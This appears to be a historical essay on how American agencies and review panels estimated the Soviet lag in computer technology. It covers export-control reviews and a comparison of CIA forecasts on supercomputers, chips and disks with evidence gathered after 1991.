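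On computers, the charge applies more to what the department omitted than to what it printed. The 1986 edition described Soviet weaknesses much as the CIA did, but it left out the lag of five to 15 years that the agencies had estimated in secret. Secrecy may not fully explain the omission. An official who reviewed the 1983 estimate for possible publication marked the figure of 15 years as sensitive in one passage but left the range of five to 15 years unmarked in another.

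The prefaces were more precise about Soviet advantages than about American ones. The 1987 preface reported that over ten years the Soviet Union had built 24,400 tanks and 90 submarines, compared with 7,100 and 43 for the United States. The same passage gave no figure for the American advantage in technology, warning only that it was under challenge. Even if each statement was accurate, the passage could leave an exaggerated impression of Soviet strength.

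Some forecasts were also too early. In the 1981 edition, the Pentagon said only that Soviet forces might have short-range laser weapons for tactical air defence by the mid-1980s. By the end of 1983, the intelligence agencies thought deployment could begin in the late 1980s.

The Pentagon argued in its defence that the public needed information the Soviet government would not provide. Weinberger said in 1986 that free people could judge their governments' policies best if they knew about Soviet forces. His successor Dick Cheney, in the preface to the US Department of Defense's *Soviet Military Power* (1990), wrote that the new edition would give little support to those who thought the threat had gone or to those who thought it unchanged. Cheney also noted that the Soviets had once denounced the series but now found it useful. Georgi Arbatov, a Soviet expert on the United States, had cited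 the 1989 edition in an argument with a prominent military figure to show that the Soviet Union had produced too many weapons.

Arbatov's use of the report is some evidence that its production figures were credible, although he was looking for support in a domestic dispute. The spending estimates had firmer support. American agencies had put Soviet military spending at 15–17 per cent of national output in the 1980s. The budget that Mikhail Gorbachev released in 1989 implied 9 per cent, but according to the 1990 edition he later admitted to between 13 and 15 per cent. Neither example tests the technology ratings, because a country could spend that much and build that many tanks whether its computers were five years behind or 15.

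## Technical reviews made for export-control policy

Officials who licensed exports had to decide whether a particular computer could go to a particular buyer. Ratings for a whole field of technology gave them little help. Estimates of the lag for a specific product were more useful because the lag limited what refusing the sale could achieve. If Soviet factories would be making an equivalent in two years, a refusal would delay the buyer by two years at most, but if they needed ten, it could matter for the machine's whole working life. Between 1979 and 1991, several review panels combined estimates of the lag with judgments about a product's military value and about whether controls could keep it out of Soviet hands.

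### The Office of Technology Assessment in 1979

Two congressional committees asked for OTA's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979). McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, chaired its advisory panel. The members came from companies such as Control Data, Texas Instruments and Bankers Trust, from universities, and from trade-union and consumer organisations. The chapter "Western Technology in the Soviet Union" cites published work in its computer section, where the table of comparable computers comes from a 1977 study by the economist Martin Cave.

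| American computer | Soviet counterpart | Soviet date | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 650 | Ural-1 | 1955 | 1 |
| IBM 702 | Ural-4 | 1962 | 7 |
| IBM 1620 | Nairi-1 | 1964 | 4 |
| IBM 7094 | BESM-6 | 1966 | 4 |
| IBM System/360 | Ryad | 1972–73 | 6–8 |

The American dates are for the first commercial installation, and the Soviet dates are for the first industrial production. Production starts before a customer has a working machine, so the table somewhat understates the lag.

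Cave also dated the first computer of each generation. The Soviet Union entered the first generation in 1952, the second in 1961 and the third in 1972, which gave lags of six, four and seven years. But the six-year lag counts from the ENIAC of 1946, which was not a commercial installation. If the first generation is instead dated from 1951, when the US Census Bureau received the first UNIVAC, a commercial computer, the lags are one, four and seven years. OTA's staff wrote in one place that the gap in computers had grown and in another that the time lag had not diminished. The lags support the first statement if the 1951 date is used, but show no clear trend with Cave's original dates.

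OTA also reported that copying a Western product took five to seven years on average, from the start of the effort until the product was ready for production in worthwhile quantities. This figure came from East European officials, and OTA did not list the products behind it. It excludes the time before copying began, so if a Soviet team started work two years after a computer's American launch, the lag would be seven to nine years.

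OTA offered Congress a range of options, including more efficient licensing, tighter controls and expanded trade, instead of a single recommendation. It thought nobody could conclusively determine the military risk of selling a product with both civilian and military uses. The relative capabilities of seller and buyer were only one of seven considerations it listed, along with the buyer's intentions and the safeguards against misuse. It suggested that officials screen applications quickly, for instance by asking whether the stated use was plausible and whether the sale involved a lot of training, and study only the doubtful ones closely.

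### The National Academies reports of 1987, 1988 and 1991

Lew Allen, a retired Air Force general and former director of the National Security Agency, chaired the 1987 panel on national security controls. The panel reviewed intelligence on Soviet acquisitions and consulted outside experts, but did not show how it derived its estimate of an average Soviet lag of five to ten years.

The National Academies panel's main contribution was to separate the ways technology reached the Soviet Union. Senior Western intelligence officials considered espionage the most valuable to the Soviet military, followed by illegal diversion of controlled goods and then purchases of uncontrolled ones. Export licensing does little to stop spies, so the panel argued that successful espionage could not justify tighter controls on civilian products. It also found the Pentagon's study of the costs of technology transfer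 unconvincing.

By Soviet estimates, about 70 per cent of the items the Soviet Union acquired in the West in 1976–80 were subject to national security controls. The share was apparently about the same in 1981–85, when controls were stricter. The stricter controls may still have worked, because the Soviet Union might have obtained many more items without them.

The panel supported continued controls, provided other supplier countries took part. It thought losing a few units of most products would have little military significance. The exception was keystone equipment, its term for machines that help a factory make large quantities of other hardware.

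The State Department requested the next study, *Global Trends in Computer Technology and Their Impact on Export Control*, and Goodman chaired its 17-member committee. *Panel Urges More Flexible Controls On Computer Exports* (Reppert, 1988) reports that the committee put the Soviet Union about five to ten years behind the West in many computer technologies. The committee also analyzed the world market, where powerful computers were becoming cheap, plentiful and portable. It recommended that the government publish a list of such products and stop controlling them, at least in trade among CoCom members. Controls could then concentrate on supercomputers, advanced chip-making lines, computer-aided design systems and certain magnetic materials.

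The committee's draft was evidently unclassified, because it circulated by e-mail to addresses including Digital Equipment Corporation, RAND, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. One member, the computer scientist John McCarthy, called the draft's line "moderately hardnosed". In *Comments on draft of Global Trends in Computer Technology*, McCarthy (1988) objected that the draft assumed too much about future American attitudes towards the Soviet Union. He wanted technical advice that would remain useful whether Washington decided to help the Soviet economy or to restrict trade further.

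The 1991 report *Finding Common Ground* had a main panel and a separate subpanel on computers. The main panel examined intelligence up to the end of 1990, some of it highly classified, and went on fact-finding missions in Europe and Asia. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Acquisition of Sensitive Western Technology* (1991) gives the main panel's estimate that the Soviet Union was at least five to ten years behind in most key technologies. The panel noted that the United States had led in 15 of the Pentagon's 20 technology areas in 1990, compared with 13 in 1986, and concluded that the American advantage had grown.

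The change in the count is weak evidence for that conclusion. The two new American leads were in aerodynamics and power sources, but the Pentagon had redefined power sources from mobile power to pulsed power. It had also dropped nuclear warheads from the list and added armour materials. In a memorandum on the 1986 chart, the CIA had already counted 15 American leads, because it rated the United States ahead in optics and electro-optical sensors.

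The main panel made a more useful criticism of the intelligence, which was that analysts still tended to infer Soviet needs from the design of Western weapons. A Western missile might need a certain chip while its Soviet counterpart did the same job without it. The panel recommended that the agencies study how Soviet industry actually used technology.

Goodman also chaired the computer subpanel, and seven of its members had worked on *Global Trends*. The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) drew heavily on that study and did not estimate the lag in years. It reported Soviet admissions that the country's microelectronics industry could no longer make the parts needed to keep copying Western computers. The ranges of 1987, 1988 and 1991 are not three independent measurements, because the main panel of 1991 set out to update the 1987 report and Goodman led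 the work on computers in both 1988 and 1991.

### Converting a lag into a performance limit

One way to set a limit is to allow the sale of any computer no faster than the best the Soviet Union can make for itself. If the fastest Western machine has speed P, Western speeds double every D years and the Soviet lag is L years, the limit is

T = P × 2^(−L/D)

At the end of the 1980s, the American limit for supercomputers was 100 megaflops, or 100 million floating-point operations (calculations on numbers with decimal fractions) a second. If the fastest Western machine ran at 1,600 megaflops and speeds doubled every two years, that limit would be right for a lag of eight years. A five-year lag would justify a limit of 283 megaflops, and a ten-year lag would justify a limit of 50. Estimates of the lag usually ranged from five to ten years, which leaves the proper limit uncertain by a factor of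 almost six.

Overestimating the lag makes the limit too tight. If officials assumed eight years and the true lag was six, they would block 100- to 200-megaflop machines that Soviet industry could already match. If they assumed five years and the true lag was eight, the limit would be too loose, and they would approve machines almost three times as fast as the best Soviet ones. These figures only illustrate the method. Actual limits also depended on what allies would agree to and on the performance military tasks required.

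A fixed limit becomes tighter every year, even if the lag stays the same. Four years later, the fastest Western machine in this example would run at 6,400 megaflops, and a limit of 100 would be right only for a lag of 12 years. Leaving the limit unchanged has the same effect as adding a year to the estimated lag every year, whatever the doubling time.

The subpanel considered the 100-megaflop limit obsolete. Experts expected desktop computers to pass it in 1991, which would raise the number of sites to police from a few hundred to tens of thousands. The next limit had the same problem. In early 1993 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of 195 million theoretical operations a second, a different unit from megaflops. Goodman (1997) reported in *The Global Diffusion of Computing* that manufacturers were making millions of microprocessors a year with half to four times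 that performance.

*Global Trends* had proposed controlling a fixed percentage of the most powerful computers instead. Such a limit would rise as technology advanced, but it would also depend on how many small computers there were. If 1,000 of the world's 100,000 computers were supercomputers, controlling the top 1 per cent would cover exactly those. If sales of personal computers then raised the total to a million, the top 1 per cent would also include 9,000 less powerful machines.

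The subpanel also proposed a "sunset" rule, under which controls on a product would end after a set number of years unless a government agency objected. It suggested ten years for a computer costing $1 million or more and two years for one costing $4,000 or less. The rule would keep a million-dollar computer under control five years too long if Soviet industry matched it in five years, and would release it two years early if that took 12. The subpanel wanted no automatic release for manufacturing equipment, which stays useful much longer and could help a country build its own industry.

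### Foreign availability

A lag in Soviet production matters less if the Soviet Union can buy the product elsewhere. When American officials assessed foreign availability, they considered other suppliers as well as Soviet factories. A comparable product from either gave the government grounds to remove an export control. By the late 1980s, a Soviet buyer could legally obtain personal computers made entirely in Taiwan or South Korea, even though Soviet factories were years behind in making them.

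The United States was seldom the only possible supplier. By one estimate in the OTA study, American firms made $44 million of the $150 million in Western computer sales to the Soviet Union between 1972 and 1977, although some industry experts thought these figures too low. The study found that Soviet buyers chose American computers when they were much better but otherwise preferred suppliers whose governments issued licences faster.

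The National Academies subpanel found the assessment procedure seriously flawed. Agencies disagreed about what counted as "availability-in-fact", "evidence of use" and "sufficient quantity", and each could interpret the terms to suit its own concerns. For example, whether an agency considered a few foreign machines sufficient could depend on whether it wanted to end the control. Asking for evidence that the target country was already using the product also meant that a control could end only after it had failed to keep the product out.

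To avoid some of these arguments, the subpanel proposed a test for when a computer had become a commodity that no government could control. The computer had to meet six of eight conditions:

- Manufacturers had made at least a million units.
- It cost less than $25,000.
- At least two countries outside CoCom produced it.
- Buyers could get it through several channels.
- Another product could do similar work.
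- It took up less than a cubic metre.
- Buyers needed no special qualifications.
- It needed no maintenance, or firms other than the maker could provide it.

Personal computers compatible with IBM's PC/AT easily met the subpanel's test for a commodity. The test did not depend on uncertain estimates of the Soviet lag. It also did not depend on a product's military value, because the subpanel thought that trying to control a commodity was futile, however useful it was.

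The subpanel argued that anyone could hide, copy or transmit a program, so it recommended ending controls on software sold over the counter. McCarthy thought software was easier to control than the *Global Trends* draft suggested, because users of a major program also need corrections, updates and accurate manuals. He believed that Soviet users, lacking this support, had often had to give up compatibility with the original program. If so, a copied program could be up to date at first but fall years behind as new versions came out.

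### Three readings of a large lag

Supporters of export controls could treat a lag of five to ten years as proof that the controls were working. OTA described a middle position in the American debate, between expanding trade and restricting it. People who held it thought the controls were working as long as they delayed the Soviet Union or made technology difficult and costly to acquire.

Goodman's committee drew a different conclusion in 1988. According to Reppert, it argued that the lag was now so large that some Western technologies, if diverted for direct use in production, would "help the Soviets tremendously". Such diversions had already occurred. In 1983 a West German dealer, Richard Mueller, tried to send seven of Digital's VAX computers, which were useful for designing chips, to the Soviet Union. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the equipment, but some got through.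 Around the same time, the Soviet Union bought several milling machines from the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and used them to mass-produce quieter ship propellers.

A third view was that Soviet industry could not make good use of the technology it bought. Gustafson (1981), in *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a RAND report for the Pentagon's advanced research agency, examined five Soviet attempts to manage innovation better. He concluded that obstacles inside the Soviet economy had far more effect than even the strictest Western embargo could. Soviet engineers had learned little from imports in lagging industries but much more in high-priority fields, mainly military ones, where they were already skilled, so he supported controls in those fields.

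The second and third views are compatible, because using a machine is different from learning to make one. If computer speeds double every two years, a five-year lag makes an imported machine 5.7 times as fast as the best domestic one, and a ten-year lag makes it 32 times as fast. A larger lag therefore makes an import more valuable to its user, but it also makes local engineers less likely to be able to reproduce the machine. Controls on finished supercomputers make most sense if the main danger is their use, while controls on know-how make most sense if local engineers are good enough to learn from it.

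The people involved in the reviews also had interests in the outcome. Control Data, for example, had an employee on OTA's advisory panel and had lost the sale of its Cyber 76 to export controls. According to *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, the 1987 National Academies report estimated that the controls cost American exporters $9.3 billion a year. A computer company could argue that controls were pointless if the lag was short, or that Soviet industry could not copy its products if the lag was long. Defence officials could argue for controls in either case, by saying that a long lead was worth protecting or that a short one was in danger.

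But industry and defence sometimes agreed. By 1997, Goodman reported, some Pentagon users of commercial supercomputers thought that a strong American computer industry did more for national security than export controls did. Company engineers also knew how long it took to get a new product into production, which reviewers needed to know. Having both groups on a panel helped expose weak arguments, but panels still lacked evidence on what Soviet factories did with their imports.

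### Evidence that could separate the readings

An analyst could divide the lag into the time before the Soviet Union obtained a product and the time after. Export controls mainly lengthen the first period, while problems with absorbing the technology mainly lengthen the second. OTA reported such a division for the chemical industry of around 1960. Western technology was three or four years old when the Soviet Union bought it, and importing and absorbing it took another six or seven years, so about two-thirds of the ten-year lag came after the decision to buy.

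If copying a computer took five to seven years, as the East European estimate suggests, it would account for most of the seven or eight years by which Ryad trailed the System/360. This supports Gustafson's view but does not prove it, because controls on manufacturing equipment could also have lengthened the copying stage. To judge their effect, an analyst would need to know which projects had been short of Western equipment.

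Comparing industries under strict and loose controls would also help. Soviet buyers ordered more than $3.5 billion in complete Western chemical plants between 1971 and 1975, yet the CIA found no noticeable advance in the overall level of plant technology. Fiat supplied the technology for a huge car factory and trained 2,500 Soviet technicians in Italy. The Soviet Union renewed the contract in 1970 and again in 1975, which OTA took as a sign that Soviet engineers had not significantly improved on the technology. Both cases suggest a lag could persist without a strict embargo. However, many of the chemical plants were still new when the CIA studied them, and chip technology changed much faster than car technology.

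A change in the controls would be a better test, because the industry and the economic system would stay the same. In June 1990 CoCom stopped controlling many common computers. If the embargo had been the main obstacle for Soviet manufacturers, they should have started to catch up once they could buy Western machines and parts freely. But the subpanel reported in 1991 that demand for Soviet-made personal computers had dropped sharply as Western ones became available. It was too early to judge the effect on manufacturing, and the Soviet economy was in turmoil. Still, the drop in demand showed that better access could reduce the lag for Soviet computer users while leaving manufacturers further behind.

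## How the estimates compare with what was learned after 1991

After the Soviet collapse, researchers could ask the designers of Soviet computers when their machines had really worked and how many the factories had built. Wolcott's *Soviet Advanced Technology* (1993) gave the fullest account of the fastest machines. Vsevolod Burtsev, who had led the Elbrus project, gave his own account in an interview with the Russian trade magazine *Elektronika: Nauka, Tekhnologiya, Biznes* (2000). *High-Performance Computing*, a joint American and Russian paper of the early 1990s by Goodman, Levin and colleagues, described what Russian chip factories could make. These sources are a good test of the American forecasts about supercomputers, but they contain much less about memory chips and minicomputers.

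### The forecasts and their outcomes

| Forecast | Outcome | Source for the outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971: with Western help, a computer fit for record-keeping might appear by 1975, copied from a 1964 design | The first Ryad models, based on IBM's System/360, arrived in 1972–73 | CIA | Right |
| 1985: no supercomputer before 1985, but probably one within three years | The Elbrus-2 went through state tests in 1985 and entered series production in 1987 | Wolcott | Right for 100 million operations a second, too optimistic for a match to the Cray-1 |
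| 1985: a 32-bit minicomputer compatible with Digital's VAX by the end of the year | Depends on the first delivery of the SM-1700 | None | Open |
| 1985: no production of 256-kilobit DRAM until the late 1980s | Series production was starting in 1987; reliable volume came later, if at all | A CIA report of 1987; Goodman and colleagues | Probably right |
| 1985: the American lead to grow by one to three years by 1986 | Still no Soviet match for Intel's 386 of 1985 by the end of 1991 | Goodman and colleagues | Direction probably right, top of the range impossible |
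| 1985: an even chance of a breakthrough in a field such as optical computing | An optical computer project had only models in 2000 | *Elektronika* | Did not happen |
| 1985: new versions of the M-10 through the 1980s | Its successor, the M-13, passed state tests in 1990 | Wolcott | Right |
| 1986: no machine in the Cray-1's class before the early 1990s | The Elektronika SSBIS went through state tests in 1989, and users had two by the end of 1992 | Wolcott | About right for users, slightly pessimistic for prototypes |

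In 1971, the CIA's economists forecast that the first Ryad models would arrive in 1975. The forecast was good but cautious, as the models arrived two or three years before that date. The evidence for this was available long before 1991.

The forecast about optical computing is harder to judge. In 2000 Burtsev was still building models of a machine that would use light to carry data between its parts. The lack of a breakthrough does not show that the odds were wrong, because an event with an even chance fails to happen half the time. The CIA also set no deadline for the breakthrough, so nothing could have proved the forecast wrong.

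Under the CIA's own rule, the Soviet VAX-compatible minicomputer, the SM-1700, dates from when a customer first received a working machine. The agency expected Soviet designers to copy the VAX 11/750 rather than the original 11/780 because the 11/750's processor took up four circuit boards instead of 23. Even if the forecast was right, the Soviet machine came seven years after the first VAX.

### When the Soviet Union got a supercomputer

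In March 1985 the CIA suspected that Burtsev was still trying to perfect a prototype of the Elbrus-2, which was nearly right. According to Wolcott, the first prototypes were running in 1984, and a version with two processors went through state tests in 1985. A ten-processor machine started work in February 1986 and series production began in 1987, all within the three years the agency had allowed. The CIA was less well informed about the project's politics. It described Burtsev as the director of his institute with a free hand over the Elbrus, but he had lost the post in 1984 after growing criticism of the delays.

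Whether the Elbrus-2 was a supercomputer depends on the measure. With ten processors, it could do about 125 million operations a second on a standard mix of instructions, which met the Soviet promise of more than 100 million. But its theoretical peak on floating-point calculations was 94 megaflops, 59 per cent of the Cray-1's 160. The CIA had used the Cray-1 as its standard when it wrote that the Soviet Union had no supercomputer.

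Peak speed exaggerates the difference for ordinary work. The Cray-1 and its successors reached their peak only on vector calculations, which apply the same operation to a long list of numbers. A processor of the later Cray X-MP had a peak speed 22 times that of an Elbrus-2 processor. But Wolcott reports that on 24 test programs, some unsuited to vector processing, the Cray processor averaged 15.3 megaflops and the Soviet one 2.7, so the Cray was only 5.7 times as fast. In May 1986 the CIA estimated that the best Soviet scientific computers were at least 20 times slower than Western ones. That estimate fits the peak speeds of single processors much better than their performance on mixed work.

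In 1986 the agency expected no Cray-1-class machine before the early 1990s, several years later than its 1985 forecast had implied. The first Soviet computer to exceed the Cray-1's peak speed was probably the Elektronika SSBIS, which Soviet engineers had modeled on the Cray family. Each of its processors could reach 250 megaflops. The first prototypes were nearly finished in 1989 and went through state tests that year, 13 years after Cray Research delivered the Cray-1. Two were at user sites by the end of 1992. Whether measured by the tests or by the machines' presence at user sites, the 1985 forecast was too early and the 1986 forecast was more accurate.

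Another supercomputer, the Modular Pipeline Processor or MKP, had a peak of 600 megaflops. Its first full prototypes were completed in 1990 but weren't ready to run their first test software until that December. Factories had built four by the end of 1991 and made none in 1992. Ivannikov, Gaisaryan and Tomilin also report in *System Software of the Elektronika SSBIS* that several copies of both machines existed by 1991. Hardly any scientists had access to these machines, but an analyst who judged the lag by the peak speed of the best prototype would have found a remarkable Soviet recovery around 1990.

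### Output, breakdowns and access

The Elbrus-2 did little to change the overall balance. By Wolcott's figures, factories made about 100 Elbrus-2 processors between 1985 and 1989, half of them for five ten-processor installations, and had made just over 200 by 1992. At 9.4 megaflops each, 200 processors come to 1,880 megaflops, or about as much as 12 Cray-1s. Goodman and colleagues put the number of large Cray computers in use in the early 1990s at just over 300. Most of these were faster than the Cray-1, so all the Elbrus-2 processors together had less than 4 per cent of the capacity that this one American company had installed worldwide.

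Counting the Soviet Union's older scientific computers would not have changed this comparison much. Factories had made hundreds of BESM-6s, each of which ran at about one megaflop, according to Mitropolsky's *Multi-architecture Computing Supersystems* (2016). Every hundred of them would add about 0.6 of a Cray-1 equivalent.

The Elbrus-2 also broke down often. An official analysis from the time of the state tests found that each processor failed after 92 hours on average. If failures came at random, a calculation that needed all ten processors for eight hours had a 58 per cent chance of being interrupted. The system could switch to another processor and restart from a saved point, and technicians could usually repair the fault in about 36 minutes. A site with a skilled crew could therefore keep the machine running almost all the time, but one user told Wolcott that running jobs on it was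 "nerve-wracking".

The main cause of the failures was a package that held eight to ten separate chips. In 1989 factories replaced these packages with gate arrays, single chips containing many logic circuits, and by some reports the average time between processor failures rose to between 240 and 500 hours. Wolcott regards the machine as acceptably reliable only from then on. By that date the lag behind the Cray-1 is 13 years, or nine if measured to the state tests of 1985.

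Nearly all the Elbrus-2s went to restricted sites, including the nuclear weapon designers at Arzamas-16, the rocket designers at Energiya and Mission Control in Moscow. This supports the CIA's view that priority users had much better computers than everyone else. It also partly supports John Thomas's assumption that the military had better machines than the computing centres he had visited. But the CIA had followed the Elbrus project for years, and the machine's published speed was roughly correct.

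Ordinary users could wait years for a working computer after its hardware began to arrive. The Estonian Academy of Sciences announced that it would have an Elbrus-1 by the end of 1980. Some parts had come by the end of 1981, but the computer did not run until 1986, after the Estonians had bought cooling equipment from Finland. It then had only about 70 megabytes of disk and drum storage, and the scientists did not use it much. An analyst who assumed the computer was in use once the hardware arrived would have been at least four years too early for these users.

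Some of what the CIA heard about the Elbrus-1 may have described a different processor, the SVS-1. The agency had estimated Elbrus-1 output at five to ten a year. Almost all the machines its informant knew of had a single processor, which the agency suspected was a sign of trouble with the operating system. According to Wolcott, factories made 60 to 100 SVS-1s between 1979 and 1987, or seven to 11 a year, which is close to the CIA's estimate. The SVS-1 ran BESM-6 programs, and an Elbrus cabinet could hold one or two of them. If the informant was describing these machines, the lack of extra processors was not evidence of trouble with the operating system.

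The CIA seems to have underrated one Soviet machine, the PS-2000, when it doubted the very high speeds reported in the Soviet press. Wolcott found that the PS-2000 gave geologists 10 to 100 times the computing power they could generally get elsewhere, for work that did not need great precision. The reported speeds were real for some seismic calculations but were not a reliable guide to the machine's performance on general scientific work. Factories made about 200 of the machines.

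### Memory chips, microprocessors and disks

The CIA's forecast that the 256-kilobit DRAM would not enter production until the late 1980s agrees with its later report that series production was starting in 1987, but this is not an independent check because both came from the CIA. Goodman and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about production volume. They reported that the Russian industry had never achieved large-scale, reliable production of chips with features smaller than 1.5 microns, a level they equated with about 30,000 transistors per chip. A 256-kilobit DRAM has at least one transistor for each of its 262,144 bits, far more than 30,000.

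If the figure of 30,000 applied to memory, Soviet factories could not have made these DRAMs reliably in large numbers. But the figure may describe processors, because a memory chip repeats one simple cell many times and can hold far more transistors than a processor made by the same process. The forecast was probably right about when production started, but the evidence is too weak to show when computer makers could get a dependable supply.

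According to the same paper, Russian factories had not made a single-chip microprocessor as complex as Intel's 386, which dates from 1985. By the end of 1991, the lag was therefore at least six years, the top of the range of four to six years that the CIA had estimated for microprocessors in 1985.

Some increase by 1986 is therefore plausible, but three years was too much. If Soviet technology had stood still, the lag would have grown by one year every year. The CIA used information available up to November 1984, so by the end of 1986 the lag could have grown by just over two years at most. A three-year increase would mean that Soviet products had got worse or that the analysts had changed their measure.

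Later evidence supports the CIA's estimate of a lag of about ten years in disks. Wolcott reports that the largest drive in series production in the Soviet bloc held 317.5 megabytes and became available in 1984–86 or later. IBM's drive of the same capacity, the 3350, dates from the mid-1970s. As late as 1991, some Elbrus sites had only 100-megabyte disks.

The gate arrays for the Elbrus-2 show how far production could trail design. Engineers developed them in 1983–84 and built the first processor with experimental chips in 1986, but factories did not use them in regular production until 1989, five or six years after the design. In 1981 the CIA had estimated that the Soviet Union was about six years further behind in chip production than in chip design. One case cannot prove a general rule, but this delay fits the CIA's description.

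### Rival accounts and the effects of the collapse

Many of the people who supplied the new evidence had been competing for the same money. In his interview with *Elektronika*, Burtsev blamed his former colleague Boris Babayan and his successor as director, G. G. Ryabov, for ending his work on a vector processor for the Elbrus-2. He also dismissed Babayan's Elbrus-3 as stillborn. He said a prototype existed by 1988, never worked properly and was scrapped in 1994. Wolcott, writing in 1993, described a prototype processor as still nearing completion. The two accounts differ by five years on the prototype, but in both the Soviet Union had no working Elbrus-3, which is what matters for the lag.

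The sources also disagree about how many Elektronika SSBIS computers there were. Wolcott's figures for the end of 1992 imply six, two with users and four idle for lack of buyers. Burtsev remembered four, which he had to dismantle after the project lost its funding. These may be the four idle machines.

Designers could also choose a favourable milestone for comparison. Mitropolsky, who worked on the Elektronika SSBIS, wrote that some ideas in a later project of his had been up to ten years ahead of foreign work, but acknowledged that the project remained a concept because conditions never allowed engineering work to begin. The date of an idea can show originality, but comparing it with the delivery date of an American computer would make a Soviet lag look like a lead.

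Important gaps remain, especially on the military side. Wolcott could not find out how many M-10s the factories had made, or what their designer, Kartsev, had worked on during the 1960s. Historians may still find machines or production records that change the estimates for that period.

The industry's fate after 1991, including its failure to produce either the Elektronika SSBIS or the MKP in volume, is poor evidence of what the same factories could have done with Soviet funding in 1988. The SSBIS needed connectors from Armenia, where production had almost stopped, and the supply of Bulgarian disks had broken down. An MKP prototype cost 10 to 15 million rubles in 1991, when few organisations could pay. The troubles of the Elbrus-2 between 1985 and 1989 are better evidence, because the old system of suppliers and military customers was still working.

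### Whether the lead grew, and how large it was

The CIA was right that the American lead in the fastest computers was growing. The BESM-6 went into production about four years after customers received the comparable IBM 7094. The Elbrus-2 entered series production 11 years after the Cray-1, and its peak speed was lower. The lag grew partly because the Soviet Union went so long without a successor to the BESM-6. The Soviet Union had not matched the 386, which suggests that the lag in microprocessors was not shrinking, although economic disruption may account for some of the delay after 1989. The new evidence does not show whether the lag in minicomputers grew.

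The CIA's estimates of the size of the lag were also reasonable where they can be checked. In May 1986 it put the lag in supercomputing at about ten years. The Elbrus-2 implies a lag of at least nine years if dated by its state tests and 11 if dated by series production, while the Elektronika SSBIS implies 13 if dated by its tests. Ten years was therefore about right for the first trials of the Elbrus-2, which was slightly slower than the Cray-1, but too low for the Elektronika SSBIS, which was a true equivalent. The CIA also warned that quality and volume would add several years, which fits the Elbrus-2, since it became acceptably reliable only four years after its state tests.

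Burtsev gave a higher estimate for components, telling *Elektronika* that Soviet chips were already more than ten years behind in the 1970s. This agrees with the American estimate of 10–12 years for microelectronics in the mid-1970s, which looks too high judging by other dates. But Burtsev was giving a round number from memory. He also had a reason to stress how poor the chips had been, because he was arguing that good design could make up for them.

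### Why the machines were late

The designers' accounts largely confirm the causes Goodman and the CIA had given. According to Wolcott, the Elbrus project involved hundreds of enterprises, and its director had to negotiate for new parts with the factories, their ministries and often the Communist Party's Central Committee. Most parts came from a single factory, whose managers usually preferred products they already knew how to make.

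Some engineers estimated how long particular delays lasted, which the earlier studies had not attempted. One estimated that a year to a year and a half of debugging was lost because switching a processor on and off tended to damage its chips. Cracks in the ceramic frames of the gate arrays caused at least another year of delay. Several Elbrus-2s built in 1985 did not work, reportedly because of these cracks. Burtsev recalled that faulty chips, especially in the memory, halted work for a year. He blamed incomplete copying of the originals, and said that chips from one plant worked very well while those from another lost their airtight seal. These delays may overlap, so adding them could count the same months twice.

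Wolcott's evidence also qualifies the CIA's view that poor coordination between design institutes and factories was a general cause of the lag. Burtsev's institute worked closely with the plants that assembled its computers, and engineers from both met almost daily while building prototypes. Its worst problems were with chip factories in another ministry. The institute's ambitious designs made these problems worse, because each new Elbrus needed new chips, circuit boards, connectors and cooling at the same time.

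The PS-2000's designers almost always used parts that factories were already making, had a clear purpose in oil and gas exploration and worked with a nearby plant they knew well. They had a prototype within four years of getting funds in 1976, and series production began a year later. The Elbrus-2 took more than 15 years to reach the same stage. Central planning alone cannot explain the difference, because both projects were part of the same planned economy. Planning did most harm to projects that depended on many new products from other organisations.

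Copying was another disputed cause. One of the MKP's engineers told Wolcott in 1991 that copying Western machines without the same components or continuous access to their documentation was a dead end that kept Soviet designers behind. The Elektronika SSBIS project partly supports his view. Its sponsors chose a Cray-like design because they hoped a proven architecture would save time, but it still took more than ten years. However, the Elbrus designers, who did not copy a Western machine, took even longer.

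### What Soviet officials and designers believed

Some Soviet leaders were at least as pessimistic as the CIA. Leese (2023), in *The Cold War Computer Arms Race*, quotes the American journalist and former official Leslie Gelb on an off-the-record conversation with Marshal Ogarkov in 1983. Ogarkov said that Soviet weapons could not match the quality of American ones "for a generation or two", because modern military power depended on computers. He said that young American children played with computers, while some offices in the Soviet Defence Ministry did not have one. He thought that catching up would require an economic revolution and wondered whether that was possible without a political one.

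Gelb published this account in 1992, nine years after the conversation and shortly after the Soviet state fell, so hindsight may have influenced his memory of it. Ogarkov was also a prominent advocate of modern weapons, so he had an interest in stressing the gap. His "generation or two" cannot be compared directly with a lag in years, since he could have meant generations of weapons or of people. But his remarks support the CIA's view that political control held back the spread of computers. He told Gelb that the country could not make them widely available, for reasons Gelb knew well.

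The Soviet leadership also treated the gap in supercomputers as serious. According to Mitropolsky, the electronics ministry and the Academy of Sciences decided in 1978 to build a system about 100 times as fast as existing Soviet machines. Wolcott adds that the Cray-1 had alarmed senior figures in the military industries. *Scientific Computing in the Soviet Union* reports that in April 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev called supercomputer development a top-priority task.

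The designers were more hopeful. In the same article, McHenry and Wolcott report that leading Soviet specialists expected a prototype capable of a billion instructions a second by 1990 and one ten times as fast by about 1995. A pair of MKPs had a theoretical peak of 1.2 billion calculations a second, but the prototype had barely begun to run software, so the specialists at best came close to their first target. The Elbrus-3, ordered in 1985 with a goal of ten billion a second, never worked. The CIA's forecasts were more accurate, partly because its analysts, unlike the designers, did not need to persuade a ministry to pay for the machines.

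A joke circulating in Moscow was much gloomier. As Janouch tells it in *The Crisis in Soviet Computer Science*, Japanese experts come to assess Soviet electronics and are asked how long it will take to catch up with Japan. They reply that they had thought the Soviet Union was 15 or 20 years behind, but now believe it is behind forever. The joke is evidence of low morale among people who knew the industry, but its figure of 15 or 20 years is not a measurement of the lag.

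### Reviews of the CIA's record

Later reviews of the CIA's work contain no comparable assessment of its estimates on computers. Smith's comments on the agency's science and technology papers covered missiles, air defence and the development of satellites and other collection systems, but not computing. He pointed out that by 1964 better intelligence had led to more disagreement about Soviet missiles, because analysts had more data to interpret in different ways. The same could have happened with computers, where a new report might describe a prototype, a production model or a machine that did not work.

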